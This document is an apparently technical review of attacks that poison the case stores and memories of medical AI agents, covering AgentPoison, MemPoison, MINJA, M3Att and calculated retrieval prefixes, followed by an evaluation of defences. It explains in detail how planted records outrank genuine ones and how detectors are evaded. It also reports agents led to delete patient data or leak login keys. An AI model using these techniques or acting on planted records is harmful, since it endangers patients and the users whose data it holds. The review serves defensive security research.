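These rates correspond to only 21 targeted questions per template, and the examples suggest that all of them reworded one request for a drug to treat a parasite infection. The researchers also had a language model adapt the documents to suit the templates. MedSquad contains general medical information, so the test does not show how well a template would steer a search through long patient histories. The researchers did not ask people whether the templates looked suspicious.

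The attacker still has to plant documents. That is plausible if the collection includes web pages or text submitted by users, and much harder if the hospital controls every record.

### Agents that rewrite what they remember

AgentPoison assumes the store keeps each planted case word for word, as EHRAgent's memory does. Some newer agents have a language model extract the important facts from a conversation and save them in its own words. This process can remove the trigger or store it separately from the false content.

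Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison so that the planted record arrived through a conversation, and tested it on a medical agent that had 2,000 ordinary memories. When the agent stored text unchanged, the planted record ranked first for 59% of triggered queries. The figure was 10% with one memory system that rewrites text and zero with two others. Rewriting stopped this version of the attack almost completely, although it was not intended as a security measure.

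MemPoison was designed to survive such rewriting. On the same medical agent, its planted record ranked first for 79–94% of triggered queries with the three rewriting systems, and the agent's answer followed the false content for 77–94%. The attacker needs only to talk to an agent whose memory several people share, or to place text in a document that the agent will read. As an example of shared memory, Wang and colleagues give medical assistants that summarise consultations into records for several care providers. The attacker can deliver the trigger later in the same ways, or choose a phrase that the victims are likely to use anyway.

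The choice of language model mattered a lot when that model also decided what to remember. Wang and colleagues gave Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with a long-term memory, a false medical recommendation presented as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven language models they tried, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which saved the planted record in 20% of attempts. In a separate test on a personal assistant, where another system managed the memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded for 88% of triggered queries. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at refusing to store the false content than at disregarding it once stored.

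## Planted cases that ordinary queries retrieve

A planted case does not need a trigger if its embedding is close enough to those of clinicians' ordinary queries. The attacker then only has to get a record into the store, without altering any queries.

As with an altered query, a wrong case $b$ outranks the right case $a$ once $q\cdot b$ exceeds $q\cdot a$. An attacker can cause this by altering the query, which changes its embedding $q$, by planting a record, which sets $b$, or by editing the right record to hide it, which changes $a$. In the chest-pain example, the query had a similarity of 0.86 to the old dissection case, an angle of about 31°. Any record planted within that angle of the query would rank first, because the unchanged query would fall in the new record's Voronoi cell.

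The attacker needs only a rough guess at the query. If the real query lies 10° from the guess, a record placed within 20° of the guess still outranks the dissection case. If the store held a closer genuine match, with a similarity of 0.97 (14° from the query), the planted record would have to be within 4° of the guess to be sure of outranking it.

### Copying an expected question

The easiest way to place a text near a query is to copy the query into it. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) appended the information they wanted retrieved to medical questions and added the resulting texts to a medical collection. They then searched with the original questions and counted a success when the planted text was among the top two results.

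Their 225 combinations covered three collections (textbook passages, the clinical reference work StatPearls and about two million PubMed abstracts), three encoders (Contriever, SPECTER and the biomedical MedCPT), five question sets and five kinds of inserted information, such as invented personal details or diagnoses. Each row of the table covers 45 combinations.

| Question set | Average length in tokens | Success rate, lowest to highest (%) |
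|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 95–100 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 69–95 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 61–92 |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 71–99 |
| BioASQ | 17 | 58–99 |

Of the five question sets, MedQA is the closest to clinical queries because many of its questions are short patient histories, and the attack almost never failed on it. The length of the questions probably helps the attack, because the added text changes the embedding of a long question less. Xian and colleagues explain the attack's high success rates on PubMedQA the same way, but by their own count those questions average only 24 tokens, so the high rates there must have another cause.

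The success rates hardly varied between collections. For Contriever and MedCPT, 42 of the 50 rates on StatPearls match those on PubMed to two decimal places. This is surprising because the collections differ in text and size, so the result needs some caution.

To explain why copying works, Xian and colleagues measured what happens to a question's embedding when more text follows the question. With $q$ as the question, $p$ as the added text and $E$ as the encoder, they found that

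$$E(q\oplus p)\approx E(q)+v,\qquad v\cdot E(q)\approx 0$$

The added text shifts the question's embedding $E(q)$ by a vector $v$ almost at right angles to it. If the search ranks by dot product, the planted text scores about as well as an exact copy of the question, however long $v$ is. Cosine similarity falls as $v$ grows, but the planted text can still be closer to the question than genuine passages are. If $v$ is as long as $E(q)$, the planted text lies 45° from the question, whereas the genuine passages that Contriever returned lay about 70° away on average. With MedCPT, the genuine passages were 41° to 53° away, so the margin was narrower.

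The attack is even easier when the encoder skips the solution part of a record, because a false treatment there does not change the embedding.

Xian and colleagues also had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before the search, to represent an attacker who knows only roughly what users will ask. In 32 of 45 combinations, the planted text still reached the top two for at least 80% of questions. However, this test used only the textbook collection and left out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets on which Contriever had retrieved planted text least often. On MMLU-Med, rephrasing lowered the attack's average success rate from 83% to 69%. All these rates measure retrieval, not how often a language model would have repeated the planted information.

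### Calculating a closer match

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) began the planted text with a calculated prefix, ten tokens long by default, instead of the copied question. Their attacker knows the query and can obtain embeddings from the encoder, but does not need its weights. A program draws 5,000 random prefixes, measures how similar each one makes the planted text to the query, and keeps the best fifth. It then draws again, with the tokens in those prefixes more likely to appear in the same positions, and continues for 30 rounds. With OpenAI's encoder, this cost about $0.21 per query.

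They planted one text per query, for 100 queries in each of 11 collections. The planted text never reached the top five results without a prefix, but a prefix of five to ten tokens nearly always put it there in seven of the collections, including the medical collection NFCorpus. In MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, a success rate above 80% usually required about 15 tokens. In FiQA, the collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded every time with seven of eight encoders and 90% of the time with OpenAI's.

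Copying the query did worse in this comparison, reaching about 20% on ArguAna. But the prefixes had at most 20 tokens and ArguAna queries average 193 words, so the copy presumably contained only a small part of the query. The calculated prefix is more compact than a copy, but this does not contradict the high rates that Xian and colleagues obtained with complete questions.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the similarity of the fifth-ranked genuine document to the query. On NFCorpus, this averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries on which the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed. A hospital's store might therefore resist the attack better for common complaints, where it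 holds many close matches, than for rare diseases, where a doctor may rely more on a single past case.

Once retrieved, a planted text can mislead an agent and also cause it to take harmful actions. In a test of a multi-agent system that used GPT-4o, a single planted email led the agents to send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials, even though the user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common subject.

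### When the attacker cannot predict the question

A planted text is more dangerous if queries the attacker has never seen also retrieve it. Li and colleagues tested this on the encoders whose sensitivity to rewording they had measured. They sorted training queries into 50 groups and used HotFlip to create one 50-token text for each group. HotFlip swaps tokens much as GGPP does, but here the swaps made the planted text more similar to the queries in its group. They then searched with different queries and counted a search as a success if the top 20 results included at least one planted text. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

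| Encoder | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever is unusually vulnerable to planted texts, partly because it ranks by dot product. A planted text can score well by having a long embedding, even if that embedding points only roughly in the query's direction. Cosine similarity removes this advantage because it ignores length.

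These rates are for an attacker who has the encoder's weights. When Li and colleagues calculated texts for one encoder and planted them in a collection searched with another, the success rate was below 1% for every pair of encoders.

The medical figures are higher mostly because the attacker knew the questions in advance. Both of the newer studies tested the largest Qwen3 encoder. Its 5.2% on NQ is for texts that had to attract unseen questions. When Chang and colleagues calculated a separate text for each known question, the same encoder returned it every time on FiQA, even though the text had to rank in the top five instead of the top 20. Xian and colleagues had a similar advantage because they planted a copy of every question they later asked.

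The age of the encoders is also part of the explanation. Xian and colleagues used encoders from 2020 to 2023, including Contriever. HotFlip was much less effective against newer encoders, but the FiQA results suggest that these offer little protection when the attacker knows the question. Collection size is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues searched millions of passages, while the medical collections held between 126,000 and two million. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close genuine match, but size alone made no visible difference in Chang and colleagues' tests.

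An attacker who copies a question does not need an encoder, so the failure of direct transfer does not protect against copying. Chang and colleagues' prefixes also transferred better than the HotFlip texts, working on the second encoder between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders.

An attacker may also be able to imitate an unknown encoder, which Li and colleagues did not test. In *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker queries the target system, trains a surrogate encoder on the ranked results, and then uses the surrogate to calculate changes to a document.

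GTE's score of zero is encouraging, but it shows only that HotFlip found no effective text. Chang and colleagues succeeded every time against an encoder also called GTE, but that model was much smaller (139 million parameters), so the two results do not conflict.

### Poisoned images at the centre of a cluster

An attacker can aim at the middle of a dense group of stored cases instead of guessing queries. Yang, Zheng and colleagues present such an attack, M3Att, in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. M3Att targets systems that store medical images with their reports and use a new patient's image to find similar ones. Each poisoned pair consists of a slightly altered image, which gets the pair retrieved, and a false report.

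An idealised calculation shows why the centre is a good place. Suppose that all the images in a large group, including the new patient's, have embeddings of length 1 and the same similarity $s$ to one another. The average of the stored embeddings then has a dot product of about $s$ with the new image and a length of about $\sqrt{s}$, so the cosine similarity between them is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}}=\sqrt{s}$$

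With $s=0.64$, the new image has a similarity of 0.80 to the average but only 0.64 to each genuine image. A planted image at the centre would therefore rank first for every new patient in the group. Real groups are less regular, and an altered image may not reach the centre.

Chest X-rays suit this approach because they look alike. Their similarity also makes an untargeted attack difficult, since any query already has many genuine images close to it.

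The attacker needs a sample of images like those in the store. Yang and colleagues sorted such a sample into 40 clusters and averaged the embeddings of the 50 images nearest each centre. They altered one image per cluster to move its embedding towards this average, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A language model rewrote the reports to contain plausible errors, such as the wrong severity for a finding, because the model that later reads a report may reject an obvious error. The 40 poisoned image-report pairs made up less than 1% of each store.

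On IU-XRay, a collection of chest X-rays, with CLIP as the encoder, a poisoned pair ranked first for 32.6% of queries, and at least one was in the top five for 75.9%. Success rates were similar when the attacker could not calculate gradients and instead estimated them by submitting slightly different images to the encoder.

The effect on answers was smaller. Performance fell by 8.78% on average across the tasks and models, with one pair retrieved per query. The next table shows scores for GPT-5 with SigLIP as the encoder, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

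| Task | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, IU-XRay | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 77.8 | 71.7 |
| Classifying tissue samples, CRC100k | 95.1 | 85.8 |

These averages include all the queries that retrieved a genuine pair. Among queries that retrieved a poisoned pair, GPT-5 scored zero on CRC100k, no better than guessing. It still scored 87.4 on yes-or-no questions about IU-XRay, perhaps because it could often answer from the image.

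Two doctoral students in medicine then tried to find the false texts among 200 medical texts. When 20 were false, the students' average F1 score was 0.49, where 1 means finding every false text with no false alarms. Experienced radiologists who could see the images might do better.

*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the MedThreatRAG framework, which includes attacks on the text, on the image and on the relationship between the two. In the third type, the attacker plants an image and a report that contradict each other but the search still returns them together. For example, an attacker could pair an X-ray of healthy lungs with a report of pneumonia. Someone who compared the two could notice the contradiction, whereas the reports in M3Att are meant to remain believable next to their images.

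### Planting a record by asking questions

The attacks described so far require some way of adding text or images to the store. MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only an ordinary account with an agent whose users share a memory. In one version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. If the agent accepts the claim, its reasoning begins by redirecting the query from A to B, and it saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps making the same redirection. By the end, the saved question looks normal and only the reasoning is false.

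The final record lies close to genuine questions about patient A because its problem part is itself such a question. The attacker needs no knowledge of the encoder, and results were similar with all six encoders tested.

Dong and colleagues attacked EHRAgent, running on GPT-4, with 15 attack questions for each pair of patients or drugs, mixed with 50 ordinary questions. The agent produced the attack's false reasoning for 95.6% of attack questions on MIMIC-III, where the attack swapped patients, and 98.5% on eICU, where it swapped drugs. When later questions concerned the victim patient or drug, the agent produced the false reasoning 57.0% of the time on MIMIC-III and 90.0% on eICU. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed.

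As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on three of the MIMIC-III pairs fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while on eICU it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similarly worded for different patients, so records about other patients compete with the planted ones.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent under conditions they considered more realistic. They used one pair of patients, one question about the length of an intensive-care stay and 50 wordings of the false claim. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

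| Memory before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62 | 52.9 |
| Six genuine records | 2 | 3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Six genuine records | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Six genuine records | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Six genuine records | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27.3 |

Six genuine records were enough to almost stop the attack when the agent retrieved three records. Doubling the number of attack questions did not help the attacker, but the attack worked better when the agent retrieved more records.

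Three differences may explain why six records weakened the attack more here than 100 ordinary questions did in the earlier experiments. Two of the six records concerned the victim patient, whereas Dong and colleagues' ordinary questions never mentioned the victim. The new attack also used two to four attack questions instead of 15. Finally, the agent ranked records by edit distance, which makes a question that still contains part of the false claim less likely to be retrieved.

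A real hospital system may be easier to attack in this way than Sunil and colleagues suggest. They argue that its millions of records would make an attack very hard, but the total probably matters less than how many records are close to the victim's questions, as in Chang and colleagues' tests. A newly admitted patient might have no such records. The evidence for protection is also thin, since it comes from one question about one pair of patients.

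### Hiding the right record

An attacker can also make the right case harder to find. In the chest-pain example, an attacker who lowered the dissection case's similarity to the query from 0.86 to below 0.80 would bring the heart attack case to the top without altering the heart attack record or the query.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, did this by adding ten tokens to the end of a document. Their attacker does not know the query, the encoder or the rest of the collection. A language model first writes several questions that the document might answer. With $d'$ as the altered document, $X$ as a possible query on its subject and $E_s$ as a surrogate encoder, the attacker then looks for

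$$\min_{d'}\;\max_{X}\;\cos\big(E_s(d'),E_s(X)\big)$$

The inner maximum selects the query that still matches the document best, and the attacker changes the added tokens to weaken that match. In practice, the program alternates between adjusting the tokens to move the document away from the queries and adjusting the queries to bring them closer again. The resulting addition should work against many wordings.

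The researchers altered every relevant document in four non-medical subjects from BRIGHT and tested seven encoders. The average share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell from 35.8% to 28.5% with an encoder based on Qwen1.5-7B. With the smallest Qwen3 encoder, the share in the top 50 fell only from 33.3% to 32.9%. Adding more tokens made little difference.

A clinical agent that retrieves only four cases could be more sensitive to the attack, because a case ranked third or fourth would drop out of the results after falling only one or two places. But if the store held many dissection cases, another would replace the hidden one. The attack would do the most harm when a condition appears in only one or two records.

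The attacker needs permission to edit an existing record, and the added tokens might look strange to anyone who opened it. But a doctor checking the agent's sources would have no reason to open it, because the search would have returned only unaltered cases.

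## Checking the query before the search

A hospital can run a program that checks each query before the agent searches with it. The program can block a suspicious query, rewrite it, clean it or let it through. These checks only help against attacks that change the query. If an attacker has instead planted a case similar to the questions clinicians normally ask, the query is genuine and contains nothing for the program to detect.

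### Perplexity filters

Calculated prefixes and triggers often read like gibberish, and a language model can measure this. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after processing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A filter blocks queries whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

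This check works less well on long queries. Suppose an ordinary ten-token question has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds two tokens with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. The perplexity rises to about 83. In a 300-token referral letter with the same initial perplexity, those two tokens raise it only to about 21. A filter could score short sections of the letter separately, but rare drug names and abbreviations would then cause more false alarms.

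Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison against a perplexity filter and, separately, against a defence that rephrases the whole query. The table shows percentages, and the rows without a check come from their main results for GPT-3.5 with a contrastive encoder.

| Agent | Check | ASR-r | ASR-t | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | None | 98.9 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| EHRAgent | Perplexity filter | 74.5 | 59.6 | 70.2 |
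| EHRAgent | Rephrasing | 34.0 | 17.0 | 75.1 |
| Driving | None | 80.0 | 56.8 | 91.1 |
| Driving | Perplexity filter | 72.3 | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Driving | Rephrasing | 78.4 | 50.0 | 92.0 |
| Question answering | None | 65.5 | 58.6 | 65.7 |
| Question answering | Perplexity filter | 59.6 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| Question answering | Rephrasing | 94.4 | 62.0 | 60.1 |

The question-answering rows are hard to compare. Rephrasing is unlikely to have raised ASR-r from 65.5% to 94.4%, so the settings probably differed. Chen and colleagues do not name the language model or encoder used in the tests that included a check, although EHRAgent's accuracy in those tests fits GPT-3.5 rather than Llama 3.

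The perplexity filter did not protect EHRAgent. With it, fewer queries retrieved only poisoned cases, but about as many ended in a command to delete patient data as without it. The filter also seems to have blocked many genuine queries, since accuracy on them fell by 17 points for the driving agent and by about 12 for question answering.

AgentPoison gets past the perplexity filter because it favours fluent triggers. Chen and colleagues found that its triggered queries were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones by perplexity. The filter worked much better against GCG, which does not select for fluency, cutting its ASR-t on the driving agent from 37.8% to 4.6%.

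Zhou and colleagues tried using perplexity to detect texts containing emoticons and found that any threshold that caught most of them also flagged many clean texts. This result is hard to assess because the model they name, cl100k_base, is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but does not produce the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

### Rephrasing the query

Rephrasing the query can remove an attack without detecting it. It worked best on EHRAgent, where ASR-t fell to 17.0% with no visible loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe AgentPoison as resilient to both defences, but the table in their main text omits the EHRAgent results, which are in the appendix.

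In another test, GPT-3.5 reworded only the trigger, keeping its meaning, while the poisoned cases stayed the same. ASR-r on EHRAgent was then 85.1% and ASR-t was 50.0%. Rewording the trigger therefore gives little protection, and the benefit of rephrasing the whole query probably comes from dropping the trigger. EHRAgent's trigger was unrelated to the question, so a rephrasing program could easily have left it out. The driving agent's trigger resembled advice about safe driving, which such a program would be more likely to keep.

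An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that seems to belong in a clinical query, such as a phrase from a shared note template. GGPP could cause the same problem if its prefix names a second diagnosis, because a careful rephrasing might keep that diagnosis as part of the patient's history.

Emoticons are much easier to remove. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each query, searched with all five and combined the answers. The attack's success rate fell from about 100% to zero on both collections tested. None of the searches returned a planted passage, so a single paraphrase would probably have worked as well. The full procedure requires five searches and five answers per query, which Zhou and colleagues consider too slow and expensive.

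Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that rephrasing can also worsen the results for harmless queries, especially short ones. In medicine, a paraphrase could drop a "no" or change a laboratory value. If a hospital searches with the paraphrase but gives the original query to the language model, a trigger in the original could still influence the model directly.

### Classifiers trained on attacked queries

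Hu and colleagues looked for signs of GGPP inside the model that produces the embedding. In one example with GPT-J, adding a prefix suppressed the activity linked to the name in the question. They trained two classifiers, or probes, to recognise such changes. SATe uses the attention weights from every layer, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others. ACT uses only the activity of the last layer and needs about 430,000 to 450,000 inputs, compared with 4.9 to 12.4 million for SATe.

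The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked query gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Across four collections and four encoders, AUROC ranged from 86.4% to 100%. For SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the encoder closest to what a hospital might install, it was at least 99.9% with both probes.

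These results come from very small datasets. Each collection supplied 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 controls, with 60% used for training and 40% for testing. Even if a probe raised no false alarms on 100 harmless queries, its true false-alarm rate could be about 3%. At that rate, it would raise about 300 false alarms in every 10,000 queries, and those queries might not include any attacks.

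The training and test examples also came from the same attack, so the results do not show whether a probe would detect AgentPoison, or even GGPP prefixes calculated for a different collection. The controls may have made the task easier too, because their prefixes consisted of words from the correct passage. A probe could therefore have learned to detect any prefix that did not fit the question. Such a probe could wrongly flag clinical descriptions, which often mention unrelated conditions, such as an old heart attack in a patient who now has an aortic dissection.

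Zhou and colleagues had much more data for their emoticon detector. They inserted up to eight emoticons into each of about 760,000 passages, collected a similar number of clean ones and trained a small language model to tell them apart. It correctly classified 99.22% of about 7,000 test passages. But it detects only emoticons, so an attacker could switch to another kind of rare string. It might also flag a patient's harmless message that contains a smiley.

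### Queries unlike any others

AgentPoison's uniqueness loss pushes triggered queries away from ordinary ones, which suggests an obvious defence. The program could compare each new query with a collection of trusted past queries $H$ and calculate

$$s(q)=\max_{h\in H}\cos(q,h)$$

The check would flag a query if even the closest past query was not very similar. The comparison must exclude the current case store, because once an attacker has planted cases with the same trigger, a query containing that trigger has close neighbours there and no longer looks unusual.

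Patients with rare conditions also produce unusual queries. In the earlier example of two poisoned cases, a triggered query could be 30° from the nearest genuine case, a similarity of 0.87. The chest-pain query's similarity to its best match was 0.86. If past queries were spread out like the stored cases, a threshold strict enough to flag the triggered query would also flag the query for the patient with the dissection.

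An attacker who knows the threshold can also move the triggered queries closer to ordinary ones, as long as they form a tighter cluster. Suppose all texts with the trigger lie within 5° of a central direction and the nearest genuine case is 16° away from it. The poisoned cases still rank first, but a triggered query may be only 11° from a genuine case, a similarity of 0.98. Finding real words that make the texts cluster this tightly could be difficult.

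The closest published test seems to be in *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), which checks new memory records instead of queries. It looks for the opposite sign, a record suspiciously similar to past queries. A query check would share one of its limitations. The comparison relies on the query history, so a user can distort it by submitting carefully chosen queries beforehand, which could make later triggered queries look normal.

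An outlier check is also unlikely to detect GGPP or Medusa, because both move the query towards genuine records. For images, it might work better to flag X-rays that match a report unusually well, since Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that altered photographs could match a text far more closely than real photographs do. However, an attacker who knew about this check could stop altering the image once its similarity to the report reached a normal level.

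### Cleaning an image

Shang and colleagues tested Medusa against four ways of cleaning an X-ray before the search:

- random resizing and padding, which shifts the altered pixels out of position
- bit-depth reduction, which rounds brightness to fewer levels
- ComDefend, a neural network that compresses the image and rebuilds it
- DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model

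They do not state which retriever or perturbation budget they used, though the experiment just before this one used a budget of 8/255. The older attacks' success rates suggest that the retriever was BiomedCLIP, since those attacks almost always failed on MONET and almost always succeeded on PMC-CLIP, but the figures could also be averages over several retrievers. The first row of the table shows the published results for BiomedCLIP at 8/255 without cleaning. All figures are percentages.

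| Cleaning | Medusa, LLaVA-Med | Medusa, LLaVA | Older attacks, LLaVA-Med | Older attacks, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 57 | 27–31 | 24–26 |
| Resizing and padding | 52 | 51 | 20–21 | 17–21 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55 | 51 | 24–29 | 21–22 |
| ComDefend | 57 | 44 | 22–31 | 19–25 |
| DiffPure | 43 | 39 | 17–19 | 14–18 |

If the first row is the right comparison, DiffPure prevented about a third of Medusa's successes and the other methods prevented fewer. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary false alarms.

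Rounding does so little because the attack depends on the sum of changes over thousands of pixels, and rounding leaves the average change the same. Reducing brightness from 256 levels to 16, for example, leaves the levels 17 steps apart. If an attack raises a pixel by 8 steps, rounding removes the change about half the time and enlarges it to 17 steps the rest of the time, so the average is still 8. Rounding should work better in areas of uniform brightness, where all the pixels may round back to the original level.

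Shang and colleagues do not report how cleaning affects diagnoses from unaltered X-rays, though a method that removes faint patterns could also remove a hairline fracture or a small nodule. They also calculated the attack without accounting for the cleaning. An attacker who expects random resizing can average the loss over many sizes, so a prepared attacker may succeed more often than in their tests.

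### Searching with several versions of the query

The agent can also search with several versions of a query and keep the case that most of them return. Suppose it rewords the chest-pain description five times. If four versions return the dissection case and one returns the heart attack case, the agent keeps the dissection case. An attack that depends on exact wording would probably affect only some of the versions.

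The vote helps only if most of the five versions of the query lose the trigger. As a rough calculation, suppose each version independently has an 85.1% chance of returning only poisoned cases, the rate Chen and colleagues measured after rewording EHRAgent's trigger. At least three of the five would then do so 97% of the time, so the vote would make the attack more reliable. At 34.0%, the rate after rephrasing the whole query, at least three would do so 22% of the time. Rewordings of the same query are not independent, so voting would probably change both rates less than this.

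Rewording by a language model gives no guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how an added phrase will affect the versions it writes. Randomised smoothing can give one, because the program makes random changes with known probabilities. *Text-CRS* (2023) includes the standard formula for noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning result has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the winner cannot change as long as the alteration is shorter than

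$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the program estimates the two probabilities from many noisy copies.

In the chest-pain example, adding this noise to the embedding itself shows how narrow the margin between the two cases is but does not widen it. With $\sigma=0.1$, the dissection case gets about 80% of the votes and the heart attack case about 20%, so $R$ is 0.085, the same shift that was enough to swap the two cases without smoothing.

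Smoothing is more useful when the program adds noise to the image, because the encoder's response to pixel changes is much harder to calculate. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) describes a smoothed image encoder with a guarantee for the single nearest neighbour and tests it on product photographs. The guarantee does not cover searches that return several results, which the paper leaves to future work.

The noise needed to rule out an attack like Medusa would ruin an X-ray. A single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. If an attacker changes each by 2/255, the alteration has a Euclidean length of about 1.76. Even if the right report received 99.9% of the votes and the runner-up 0.1%, the formula would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.57, more than half the range from black to white. A perturbation budget of 8/255 would require a $\sigma$ four times as large.

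For text, the program can change words at random. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces some words with similar ones and takes the majority result. How a guarantee arises is easier to see if the program hides words instead. Suppose each word has a 30% chance of staying visible in each version. An attacker who replaces one word can then affect at most 30% of the versions. If the right case originally won 85% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the right case still wins by at least 55% to 40%. Two replaced words can affect 51% of the versions, which is enough to overturn the result. Since AgentPoison's trigger for EHRAgent had two tokens and GGPP's prefixes had five or ten, hiding 70% of the words would not guarantee protection against either attack.

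Most of the evidence on how much smoothing reduces accuracy comes from ranking models that score a query and a document together. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) introduced CertDR, which averages a document's score over randomly altered copies. *RobustMask* (2025) compared methods on MS MARCO using the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant result in the top ten, multiplied by 100. CertDR lowered a ranking model's result from 34.3 to 31.9, or to 19.5 when the model had not been trained on altered texts. Hiding 60% of the words at random lowered it only to 34.1. A case encoder might lose more, because it has to compress each text into an embedding without access to the other.

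### Making the encoder more robust

Developers can also train the encoder on attacked examples, so that it learns to give them nearly the same embeddings as the originals. There seems to be little published evidence on how well this works for case retrieval. Such training can also reduce ranking quality. In *RobustMask*, a ranking model trained this way had an nDCG@10 of 66.8 out of 100 on a set of web searches, compared with 71.0 for the ordinary version.

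Zhou and colleagues suggest adding rare symbols to the encoder's vocabulary and training text. They found that common emojis have much less effect than emoticons, so the idea is plausible, but they did not retrain an encoder to test it. New symbols would require further training, and the hospital would have to recompute the embeddings of all its stored cases after each change to the encoder.

### Attackers who know about the check

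An attacker who knows how a check works can account for it when calculating the adversarial text. AgentPoison does this with its fluency constraint. Hu and colleagues found that GGPP became less effective when the prompt told the model to ignore irrelevant information. They then included that instruction when calculating the prefix, and report that the attack was easy to adapt this way.

Hu and colleagues' own probes may have the same weakness. ACT is a logistic regression classifier, so an attacker with access to ACT and the encoder's weights can calculate which changes to the prefix would lower its suspicion score. The attacker could add that score to GGPP's loss and search for a prefix that both retrieves the wrong passage and gets a low score. Prefixes that meet both conditions might be rarer, but Hu and colleagues did not test this attack.

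Gowda assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its threshold. The detector's basic score measures how similar a record is to past queries, and the same similarity gets the record retrieved. Gowda proves that any small, continuous movement of the record's embedding that lowers this score also lowers the record's similarity to the query it matches best. But attackers change words, which moves the embedding in jumps. In the experiments, replacing words with synonyms evaded detection with almost no loss of retrieval success. A query check that used a score such as perplexity, which has no direct connection to what the search returns, would lack even this partial protection.

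Keeping the check secret helps only partly, because an attacker with an ordinary account can submit variations of a query and see which ones the system blocks. A hospital can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts and having someone review blocked queries, since a series of nearly identical ones would suggest an attack. These measures would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the software and can practise on it elsewhere.

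## Protecting the case store and the search

Checks on the query cannot reveal a planted case that ordinary queries retrieve, so the hospital also has to protect the case store, starting by controlling who can write to it.

### Who may write to the store

A hospital's record system can sign every case by using a secret key to compute a short code, called a digital signature, from the text of the record. The search software checks the signature before it returns the case. If somebody without the key adds a record or changes a word in an existing one, the check fails. This would stop an outsider from hiding the dissection case by adding a few tokens to it, or from inserting a trigger into genuine heart attack cases. The signature should also cover the embedding. Otherwise an attacker with access to the index could change the embedding without failing the check.

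*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists cryptographic proof of origin for agent memories as an open challenge. Deciding what a signature should certify is probably harder than the cryptography. In MINJA, the attack that needs only an ordinary account, a user's misleading questions lead the agent itself to write the false record, so the record would get a valid signature. Each record therefore needs a label that includes whose input led to it. SENTINEL, a defence described in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), labels memories by origin and tracks how untrusted input spreads.

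With such labels, a hospital can keep two stores, one for cases a clinician has reviewed and one for whatever the agent saved from its own runs and conversations. The agent would use only the reviewed cases as precedents for diagnosis or treatment. This is harder for an agent like EHRAgent, whose memory consists almost entirely of its own past runs, because those runs would have to be reviewed before they became searchable.

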